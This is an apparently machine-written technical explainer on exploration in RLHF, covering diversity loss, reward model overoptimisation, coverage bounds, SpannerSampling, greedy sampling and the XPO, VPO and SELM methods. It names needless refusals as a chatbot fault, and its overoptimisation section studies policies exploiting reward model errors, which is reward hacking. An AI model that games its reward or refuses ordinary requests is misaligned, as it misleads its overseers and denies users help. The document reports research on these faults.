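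But the bonus does the same for every rare story, good or not. Suppose there are 10,000 other stories that are no better than the ordinary one, each with a reference probability of one in a million. Together they make up 1% of the reference model's output. The bonus raises their share of the policy's output from about 1% to roughly half. There are far more ways to write an odd story than a better one, so most of the extra variety comes from stories that are no improvement.

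An entropy bonus may also fail to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that entropy regularisation, like the KL penalty, turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites Eysenbach and Levine as showing that the bonus is not enough once a policy has become confident about a poor solution.

### Measured losses of diversity

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model for meaning. A third measure, a count of contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

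Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts to see whether the RLHF model had settled into a single style. Variety fell here too, but by less. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model showed no such loss on the first two measures, so using a reward model doesn't by itself explain the narrowing. They also ran initial tests on instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

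One of their results doesn't fit the exact solution. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the supervised model and so preserve more of its variety. When they raised β, performance fell as expected, but the summaries of each post also became less varied. The policy that PPO reaches after a limited number of updates may be quite far from $\pi^*$, so the formulas shouldn't be read as a description of real training runs.

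The RLHF models lost variety, but they wrote better summaries than the supervised models, including on news articles they had not trained on. A summarising tool can work well even if it writes the same good summary sixteen times. The loss of variety does, however, limit exploration even when quality rises, because untried answers during training come only from the policy's own variety. These answers are likely to become rarer as training continues.

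These results date from 2023, and more recent work suggests that much of the loss happens before reinforcement learning starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They measured the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

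| Model | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model lost so much output diversity because its supervised stage used reasoning examples from only two teacher models. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and keeps nearly all of its diversity. The reinforcement learning stage in these models used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the last column of changes doesn't measure the effect of RLHF with a learned reward model.

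Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the narrowing remained on a set of Python programming problems and 83% on a test of following explicit instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons against the pretrained model, but the number of distinct kinds of story per prompt fell from about 6.9 to 2.6. RL-Zero kept almost all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

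An early loss of this kind matters for RLHF because the exact solution weights every answer by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If supervised training cuts the probability of a kind of bear story from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the reward model must score that kind $6.9\beta$ higher to restore its original odds against the other stories. RLHF therefore starts its search for better answers from a range that supervised training has already narrowed.

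### Where the reward model is wrong

Lambert's one exception to his claim was that the policy does get a reward for finding odd text that the reward model scores too highly. In the one-in-a-million example, if the better bear story's extra point were a mistake by the reward model, the best policy at β = 0.05 would still write that story 99.8% of the time, because training maximises the score whether or not the score is correct.

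Selecting high-scoring stories by itself causes some overestimation, even if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5, both following a bell curve. A story that scores 3 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Gao and colleagues note that in this simple case higher scores would still always mean better stories, though the improvement would be smaller than the increase in score, but the results they found in practice were worse than this.

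Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of labels, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team held back 10,000 pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

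As training went on, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. To take invented numbers for the first formula, with $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25 the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 4. By 16 it is back where it started, although the policy's measured reward has been rising all along. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to runs with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000.

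Larger reward models and more data both raised the true, or "gold", score the policy could reach. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training the reward model four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it had roughly the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result for the penalty could depend heavily on their training settings.

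Because the gold model is a network trained on a limited set of human judgements, these curves can't show exactly where people would have stopped seeing improvement. The general pattern has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Basic DPO generates no text during training, so a policy can evidently overoptimise its data just by extrapolating from too few comparisons, without searching for errors.

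Some common chatbot faults may come from the same process. Lambert and Calandra list wordiness, hedging, repeated phrases and needless refusals, such as a Llama 2 chat model refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process. They attribute these faults to reward models that overvalue certain phrases. It is hard to know how much the reward model contributes, since raters may have preferred longer and more cautious answers, in which case the problem is in the labels.

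### The theory of reward shift

A reward model can look excellent on its test data and still mislead the policy, because the policy doesn't write the kind of text that the test contains. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this into a bound. They call the problem reward shift. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that the reward model learned from, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the current policy produces. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the policy's apparent and true performance is at most

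$$C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},\qquad C(\theta)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, measured against the true reward. The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the policy's outputs follow that distribution, and it grows as the policy produces more text that was rare in it.

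The bear stories show how large $C$ can get. Suppose raters saw stories from the reference model, and the reward model scores every story correctly except the one-in-a-million story, which it gives 1 when the true reward is 0. Its typical error on the training distribution, the square root of $L_{\text{train}}$, is 0.001, so it would look nearly perfect on any ordinary test. The best policy at β = 0.05 writes that story 99.8% of the time, which makes $C$ about 998. The bound on the gap is then 0.998, and the actual gap is also 0.998, because almost all of the policy's measured reward comes from the reward model's error on that story.

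In most cases the bound will be much looser. A large $C$ shows that the reward model's error could be large on the policy's text, but a reward model that generalises well may still be accurate there. The theory also assumes that the training distribution gives some probability to everything the policy writes. If this assumption fails, the bound does not limit the error.

Developers can shrink the bound by collecting more labels of the same kind, which reduces $L_{\text{train}}$, or by labelling text closer to the policy's own, which reduces $C$. In the example, more labels on the reference model's stories would hardly help, because the error is already tiny and a rater would see the faulty story only once in a million. Labelling a handful of the trained policy's outputs would reveal the fault. Tang, Chen and He don't derive how to divide a labelling budget between the two kinds of label.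 Their analysis also splits $C$ into a part for changes in the prompts and a part for changes in the answers.

The bound also makes the earlier warning about count bonuses more precise. A bonus for unusual stories would raise $C$ by design unless the reward model also trained on judgements of those stories.

### Why finding errors is not exploration

Like exploration, overoptimisation leads the policy to unfamiliar text. UCB1 also chose slot machine B because of an inflated score, but each play produced a real payout, and the score fell as the plays added up. Optimism works as an exploration rule because trying an option corrects its estimate. In RLHF with a frozen reward model, an overrated bear story gets the same score on its ten-thousandth appearance as on its first, because no new human judgements are used to correct it.

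If the developer resumes collecting comparisons, the policy's strange stories become useful, because raters can see what the reward model got wrong. An overoptimised policy may be a good source of comparisons even if it is a poor product. However, the information comes from the raters, and the policy found those stories only because they scored well with the reward model.

Even deciding when to stop training requires judgements from outside the loop. Gao and colleagues could see the true score peak and fall because their gold model could score every policy with almost no effort. The reward that a developer watches during an ordinary run does not show this peak, so someone has to compare answers from different points in the run, and those comparisons are new human preference data.

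## What passive sampling costs in theory

In the one-in-a-million example, ordinary sampling almost never produced the better bear story, so a policy trained against a frozen reward model failed to find it. Fresh human judgements don't solve this by themselves, because people can judge only the stories the policy writes. Theorists have worked out how long such a policy can go without improving, and when ordinary sampling is enough.

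### An example with two answers

The main negative result in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* concerns Online DPO, a simple form of online RLHF. In each round, the current policy generates two answers, a rater picks one, and the pair is added to the data. The next policy is the one that minimises the DPO loss on all the data so far, and no step in this process favours untried answers.

The paper's Proposition 2.1 takes a prompt with only two possible answers and any $\beta$ below $(\log 2)/8$, or about 0.087. For each such $\beta$ there is a reference model with which, with constant probability,

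$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac18\quad\text{for every } t\le T+1,\qquad\text{as long as } T\le\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}.$$

Here $J$ is the RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. "Constant" means the probability does not shrink towards zero as $\beta$ does. The limit on $T$ is about 6 rounds at $\beta$ = 0.05 and about 134,000 rounds at $\beta$ = 0.01.

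The proof gives the ordinary story a reward of 1/2 and the better one a reward of 1. The reference model writes the better story with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is 8% at $\beta$ = 0.05 and one in 268,000 at $\beta$ = 0.01. Training starts from the reference model, so the first two samples are probably both the ordinary story, and the rater compares two identical stories. Such a pair adds $\log 2$ to the DPO loss for every policy, so the algorithm may keep the reference model and start the next round from the same position. After $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds the policy has written $1/\varepsilon$ stories, and the chance that none is the better one is roughly 37%.

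The policy misses a large gain. At $\beta$ = 0.05, a policy that always wrote the better story would receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$ = 0.125, for a total of 0.875, compared with 0.54 for the reference model.

The proof relies on breaking the tie in favour of the reference model. Another tie-breaking rule might pick the better policy, but only by luck. The proof also relies on the rater sometimes seeing the same story twice. Dwaracherla and colleagues' version of passive sampling draws again when two answers are identical. In this example, that would show the rater both stories in the first round, using about $1/\varepsilon$ samples but only one judgement. With thousands of equally ordinary stories, however, the two samples would nearly always differ, so redrawing would not help.

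As in the one-in-a-million example, a smaller $\beta$ lets a rarer story dominate the optimal policy, so the proof can use one. A smaller $\beta$ does not make sampling itself slower.

The constants in the proposition are loose, and passive sampling can fail for far more than six rounds. The same argument works if the stories have rewards of 0 and 1 and the reference model writes the better one with probability $e^{-7/(8\beta)}$. For small $\beta$, the policy is again at least 1/8 from the optimum, and the limit becomes $\tfrac12 e^{7/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 3,200 at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 20 million at $\beta$ = 0.05.

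This problem differs from the one in the Google DeepMind comparison of online and offline training, where policies did better when trained on their own fresh output. Online DPO already trains this way and still fails here. The proposition's conclusion also holds for offline and periodic DPO.

### The coverage coefficient

The cost of waiting for a rare answer depends on how much more often the optimal policy would write it than the reference model does. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers:

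$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio for any one answer is at most $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The exact solution to the RLHF objective makes the ratio equal to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so if rewards span a range $R$, the ratio is also at most $e^{R/\beta}$. In the one-in-a-million example, $C$ is about a million at $\beta$ = 0.05, where the first limit is lower, and about 22,000 at $\beta$ = 0.1, where the second is lower.

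In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) restate the negative result in these terms. In the worst case, Online DPO needs a number of judgements at least proportional to the smaller of $C$ and $e^{R/\beta}$. They interpret $C$ as roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the reference model to get a good one by chance.

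### Judgements and samples as separate costs

A sample from a language model costs far less than a human judgement, so Foster and colleagues count samples and judgements separately. In their setting, the learner receives prompts, samples answers and obtains rewards for the ones it selects. The rewards are noisy numbers, but the main algorithms also extend to comparisons between answers.

Most of their results use a simplified family of policies called linear softmax policies. A fixed function $\phi$ describes each answer with $d$ numbers, and training adjusts only a vector of weights $\theta$:

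$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle\Big).$$

For a bear story, the $d$ numbers might measure features such as its length and how sad its ending is. Foster and colleagues assume that the optimal policy belongs to this family. This implies that the difference in reward between two stories is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. The learner then has to find only $d$ weights, and a judgement about one story gives it information about others.

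A language model fits this form if only its last layer is trained, at least when it generates a single token. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a whole network can behave similarly. But real training can also change the features, and they call the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important open question.

In this setting, an algorithm can learn from few judgements without good coverage. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO, gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ judgements regardless of $C$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

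The number of samples is another matter. Foster and colleagues prove that there are cases in which any algorithm must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless for stories, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\}.$$

The first term stops mattering once $d$ reaches $1/\beta^3$, which is 8,000 features at $\beta$ = 0.05.

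In the proof, the learner must find one good answer that the reference model rarely writes. It can sample from the reference model until the answer appears, which takes about $C$ draws. It can also try different weights, but a policy is unlikely to write the answer unless its weights point in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$. The bound holds even if the learner can sample freely from every policy in the family, but it does not cover outside help, such as a contractor who writes the answer by hand.

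### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few judgements and keeps the number of samples polynomial in $C$. They call it SpannerSampling. Its first phase builds a small set of comparisons, the spanner, that covers the kinds of difference found among good answers:

1. Draw a prompt and have the reference model write two answers.
2. Subtract one answer's features from the other's to get a vector $v$, and measure how unfamiliar this difference is:

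$$u=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{past pairs}}v_i v_i^\top .$$

3. If $u$ is above a threshold, ask for both rewards, add the pair to $\Sigma$ and move to the next prompt.
4. Otherwise discard the pair without asking and draw another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If every pair differed by one unit on the same single feature, $u$ would equal $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$ after $n$ pairs. This is almost the count bonus from the Atari games, with features replacing exact counts. If raters have already judged many pairs of one sad and one happy story, another such pair has a small $u$, so the learner does not ask raters to judge it. The number of pairs that can pass the threshold depends on $d$ and the threshold, so the learner can draw millions of stories without needing millions of judgements.

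The second phase collects further judgements and repeatedly fits the weights. In each round, one answer comes from the reference model and the other from a policy based on the current weights. The predicted difference in reward does not affect the policy for any pair whose $u$ is above the threshold. This cautious rule is the opposite of an optimistic bonus, and it keeps the policy from favouring answers about which the spanner gives little information. To draw from this policy, the algorithm generates many answers with the reference model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward.

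Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of judgements is about

$$\frac{R^2 d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\epsilon,\beta\}},$$

again with no dependence on $C$. This does not prove an advantage at every $\beta$. With 100 features, a reward range of 1, and $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.1, the formula gives a million judgements. The lower bound for Online DPO is at most about 22,000 at that $\beta$, so comparing the two cannot show that SpannerSampling would need fewer. The guarantee is valuable when $\beta$ is smaller and coverage is poor.

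The algorithm also needs too much computation to be practical for a chatbot. It requires $C$, or a bound on it, as an input, and the finished policy is a sampling procedure rather than a network that writes an answer in one go. With the constants in the paper and a $C$ of a million, producing a single answer takes more than 300 million draws from the reference model. But the algorithm shows that extra sampling can replace human judgements, and a more practical method could use the same principle.

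### Why a better training loss may not be enough

XPO modifies the training loss and leaves the sampling step almost unchanged, so it is much easier to add to existing software. Foster and colleagues prove that this approach has a limit. They call an algorithm proper if every answer it sends for judgement is an ordinary sample from some linear softmax policy. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that changes only the loss. SpannerSampling is not, because it discards some samples before collecting rewards.

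The theorem assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices. If the conjecture is true, no proper algorithm can guarantee both few judgements and a running time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. SpannerSampling guarantees both, but it is not a proper algorithm.

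The proof turns a logic puzzle into a prompt. Each informative answer corresponds to a clause of the puzzle, and the hidden weights correspond to a solution. Almost every policy in the family nearly always writes a useless blank answer, unless its weights already solve much of the puzzle. Finding a policy that produces informative answers is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. But an algorithm that is allowed to filter samples can draw many answers from the reference model and keep the informative ones.

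This is a worst-case result that uses features built to be difficult, so it does not imply that XPO performs badly on real prompts. It does give a theoretical reason to choose among samples as well as change the loss. Dwaracherla and colleagues' active methods already make such choices.

### Coverage one token at a time

The earlier story depends on ten choices, each of which the policy makes 30% of the time. If the optimal policy always makes all ten, the coverage coefficient for whole stories is about 170,000, but the largest ratio for any single choice is 3.3.

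Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can use this difference. A second algorithm works backwards from the end of the answer, collecting informative partial answers and learning how to continue from each. The amount of sampling it needs depends on the largest ratio for a single token instead of for the whole answer. In some cases the token-level ratio is at most 2, while the ratio for an answer of $H$ tokens is at least $2^H$.

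The algorithm must be able to restart from partial text, which is easy with a language model. The optimal policy must also have the linear softmax form at every token, which is a harder condition to meet and does not follow from having that form for whole answers. Foster and colleagues treat the result as a proof of concept because the algorithm's other resource requirements grow much faster than SpannerSampling's.

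### The case for greedy sampling

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes one answer and the reference model writes another. A rater compares them, the algorithm fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the next policy exactly maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. The algorithm uses the estimated rewards directly, without adding a bonus for uncertainty.

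Unlike the greedy gambler, this policy still samples at random. Its total loss after $T$ rounds, measured as the sum of the gaps in $J$, satisfies

$$\text{regret}(T)=O\!\left(e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $d_E$, the eluder dimension, measures how much new comparisons can keep surprising the learner. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the algorithm solves each fitting and optimisation step exactly. The number of candidates is finite in the theorem, but standard methods can relax that. They prove a similar bound for preferences that no single score can describe, such as raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

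The KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary in two ways. First, it keeps any answer from disappearing. Every policy the algorithm can reach gives each answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. At $\beta$ = 1, an answer keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, so an unlucky early judgement cannot rule it out.

The second effect is that small errors cost very little. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $r^*$ the true one, the gap in $J$ is at most

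$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where the average is over answers from a policy between the learned and the optimal one. In an ordinary bandit with nearly tied options, the loss can be proportional to the error itself. An error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, and its square like $1/t$. Added up over a million rounds, the first comes to about 2,000 and the second to about 14, which is why the regret grows only logarithmically.

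Earlier work had reached logarithmic regret with optimism, which requires computing how uncertain each reward is. Wu and colleagues point out that this often takes a lot of computation, so matching the growth rate without it is useful. They also simulated both approaches with six possible answers, random prompts and linear preferences. Regret grew at a similar rate for both, but the greedy version's total was slightly higher.

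In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) defends greedy methods with a different measure of success. Temperature-zero regret, as Kang calls it, is the gap in true reward between the best answer and the answer that the learned reward model ranks highest, so it does not judge the whole policy. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. For offline RLHF, the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. In a simulation, the regret per round quickly approached zero, even though the policy that collected the data remained random.

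Kang assumes that the fitted class contains the true reward function. He also assumes a minimum margin, meaning that under every candidate reward function, the best answer to a prompt beats every other answer the reference model could write by at least some fixed amount. He defends this as a restriction to differences that people would notice. But changing one comma in the best bear story gives another story of almost the same quality, so the assumption seems to require treating near-copies as a single answer.

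The measure also leaves out how hard it is to find the top-ranked answer. If a reward model would score an unwritten story highest, the learner gets full credit even if the policy never produces that story. This makes sense when someone else supplies a short list of candidates. When a language model must write the candidates, the reward model's choice is still limited by the range of answers the language model produces.

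A fixed limit can still be large. In the one-in-a-million example, there is an 82% chance that 100,000 comparisons between samples from the reference model don't include the better story. If they don't, a reward model with no other information about that story can rank it correctly only by luck.

### Do the two sides conflict?

The greedy bound from Wu and colleagues has the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is also the limit on the coverage coefficient when rewards range from 0 to 1. The loss grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, but this factor can make it enormous from the start. The table lists the factor next to how long passive sampling can be stuck.

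| β | Stuck rounds in Proposition 2.1 | Stuck rounds with rewards 0 and 1 | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not apply | does not apply | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | does not apply | 3,200 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 20 million | 485 million |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 5 × 10³⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The results are therefore compatible. With every other factor set to one, the greedy bound at $\beta$ = 0.05 exceeds the number of rounds for about the first 11 billion rounds, so until then it doesn't rule out a policy that loses a whole point of reward in every round. At $\beta$ = 1, the bound is informative almost immediately.

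The offline result has an even larger factor. For the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons are enough, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover the reference model's own answers. The part before the dot is about 120 at $\beta$ = 1 and 79 billion at $\beta$ = 0.1. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and real problems may need far fewer.

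Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in their bounds is necessary. The two-answer example suggests that it mostly is for the online bound. Until the better story appears, their algorithm can draw both answers from the reference model, as in Online DPO, and ties in the fit can keep it doing so. Any bound that covers this case must allow a loss of at least 1/8 per round for all the rounds in the table's third column.

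The simulations used $\beta$ = 1, where the optimal policy can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A story that the reference model writes once in 100,000 attempts would still appear at most about once in 37,000. The experiment supports the theorem when its constant is small, but it does not test the case that worries the other side, where the constant is large.

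Optimism has a much better guarantee when $\beta$ is small. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a logarithmic bound for an optimistic algorithm with a family of penalties in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. For the usual KL penalty, the factor that replaces $e^{1/\beta}$ is $1/\beta$, or 20 instead of 485 million at $\beta$ = 0.05. However, the algorithm must solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round to compute the bonus. The choice between greedy and optimistic methods is thus partly a choice between using more judgements and using more computation.

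### Which values of β matter in practice

Published examples give only a rough idea of the $\beta$ values developers use. The experiments in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* set $\beta$ to 0.1, which is slightly above the limit in the paper's proposition, though the version with rewards of 0 and 1 covers it. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, so the greedy theorems don't apply to it.

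These numbers mean little without the scale of the rewards, since the theorems depend on $R/\beta$. If a reward model's scores for one prompt range over five points, $\beta$ = 0.05 is equivalent to $\beta$ = 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1. Foster and colleagues note that Online DPO already uses judgements efficiently when the reward range is smaller than $\beta$. The published settings are far from meeting that condition unless the rewards are on a very small scale.

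But a small $\beta$ does not by itself mean that passive sampling needs many samples. Suppose the reference model writes an excellent kind of bear story 1% of the time, and all stories of that kind are equally good. The coverage coefficient for those stories is then at most 100 at any $\beta$, and a hundred ordinary samples have a 63% chance of including one. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrained models had good coverage of the tasks tested. Such coverage may be why simple methods work as well as they do. The lower bounds matter for answers that are much better and very rare, and a developer has no direct way to measure how many of those a model is missing.

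## Adding a bonus for rarely tried answers

If training relies on ordinary sampling, a good answer that the reference model almost never writes can stay undiscovered for a very long time. One remedy that takes relatively little compute is to change the training loss so that the policy shifts towards answers it has rarely tried. Three groups released methods of this kind within about a week in May 2024: XPO, VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) and SELM (self-exploring language models).

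### Optimism as a training term

UCB1 could add a bonus to each slot machine's score because it had a count for each machine. A language model has no useful count for each story, so these methods apply optimism to the reward function as a whole. Many reward functions fit a given set of comparisons about equally well, and an optimistic learner acts on one that promises good results:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big[L(r)-\kappa\max_\pi J(\pi;r)\Big].$$

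Here $L$ is the usual reward-model loss, $J(\pi;r)$ is the RLHF objective under reward function $r$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the optimism. If raters have never compared a surreal bear story with anything, any score for it fits the data, and the second term pushes that score up. The policy then writes surreal stories, and raters either like them or give new labels that bring the score down.

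Taken literally, this procedure requires the best policy for every candidate reward function. DPO offers a shortcut because each policy already implies a reward function. Rearranging the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives, for every answer $y$,

$$V(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value the objective can reach on prompt $x$. If the reward of one story stays fixed, lowering its probability raises $V$. Making a familiar story less likely therefore amounts to assuming that the prompt has better answers.

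### XPO, line by line

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* builds XPO on this relation. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$. The current policy writes one answer and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y$.
2. A rater picks the better answer, and the pair joins the preference data $D$.
3. Train the next policy to minimise

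$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

The second sum is the DPO loss. The first is the bonus, which lowers the probability of every answer the reference model has contributed, whether that answer won or lost. When the reference model's story wins, DPO raises its probability relative to the losing story, while the bonus lowers its absolute probability. With $\alpha=0$ the method is Online DPO, except that one answer in each pair comes from the reference model. The paper warns that if both answers came from the current policy, exploration could fail at small $\beta$ even when the reference model covers the good answers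 well.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of the coverage coefficient. Coverage measures how well the reference model's answers cover those of other policies, whereas coverability measures how well the best possible source of answers could cover them. If only two stories are possible, a source that writes each half the time keeps coverability at or below 2, however rarely the reference model writes the better one. This is why XPO avoids Online DPO's failure in the two-answer example. With real stories, coverability is small only if the possible policies are similar enough for one source to cover them all. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, so training can get stuck, and according to the paper this will probably get worse as $\beta$ shrinks.

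### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose the reference model writes happy bear stories 90% of the time, sad ones 9%, surreal ones 0.5% and garbled text 0.5%. Raters have found the happy and sad stories equally good. No comparison has included the other two kinds.

| Kind of story | Reference model | A policy with a lower XPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 90% | 45% |
| Sad | 9% | 4.5% |
| Surreal or garbled | 1% | 50.5% |

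The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of happy to sad stories, which is 10 to 1 in both columns. But the bonus term falls by $0.69\alpha$ for every past answer from the reference model, so the second policy has the lower loss. The freed probability has to go to kinds of story that nobody has judged, but the loss doesn't depend on which kinds. A policy that wrote surreal stories half the time would have the same loss as one that wrote garbled text half the time.

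If the policy then writes both garbled text and surreal stories, raters will probably reject the garbled text, and DPO will make it less likely in the next round. A surreal story that wins its comparison will become more likely. The same correction lowered the score of slot machine B, and it requires fresh judgements.

The formula doesn't stop the shift at 50.5%, either. Halving the probability of the familiar stories again lowers the loss by the same amount, and so does every halving after that. The theory avoids this by assuming that no policy in the family is more than a fixed distance from the reference model. In practice, a small $\alpha$ and a limited number of updates have to keep the policy close to the reference model.

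In a real network, the freed probability may also go to longer answers. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO and XPO and found that XPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. They point out that a bonus for making past answers less likely encourages length, since longer texts generally have lower probability.

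### VPO, SELM and a bonus that cancels out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that the optimistic formula behind these methods does nothing under the usual KL penalty. The proof is short. The best achievable value for a prompt is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;r)=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When $r$ is the reward defined by a policy in DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the sum becomes the total probability of all answers, which is always 1. The bonus is therefore $\beta\log 1=0$ for every policy.

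The same problem occurs without DPO. Comparisons measure only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every bear story changes neither the fit to the data nor the resulting policy. But it raises the best achievable value by 10 points. An optimistic learner can therefore increase its bonus without limit by raising all the scores equally, without trying anything new.

The objection is correct for this formula but not for the term that XPO minimises. In the example above, the formula gives zero for both columns of the table, while XPO's term falls by $0.69\alpha$ per familiar answer. The two differ because XPO in effect rewards $V(x)-r(x,\tilde y)$, the best achievable value minus the reward of the reference model's answer. Adding 10 points to every score leaves this difference unchanged, so the learner can only increase it by expecting some answers to be better than the reference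 model's.

The other two methods fix the zero point of the scores in different ways:

- SELM's formula subtracts the reward of a reference answer from the reward of the policy's answer. After the DPO substitution, what remains is the same kind of term as XPO's.
- VPO assumes a special distribution of answers whose average reward is zero. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so the implementation uses rejected answers from the preference data. The critique objects that rejected answers don't have an average reward of zero, which leaves a gap between VPO's theory and its code.

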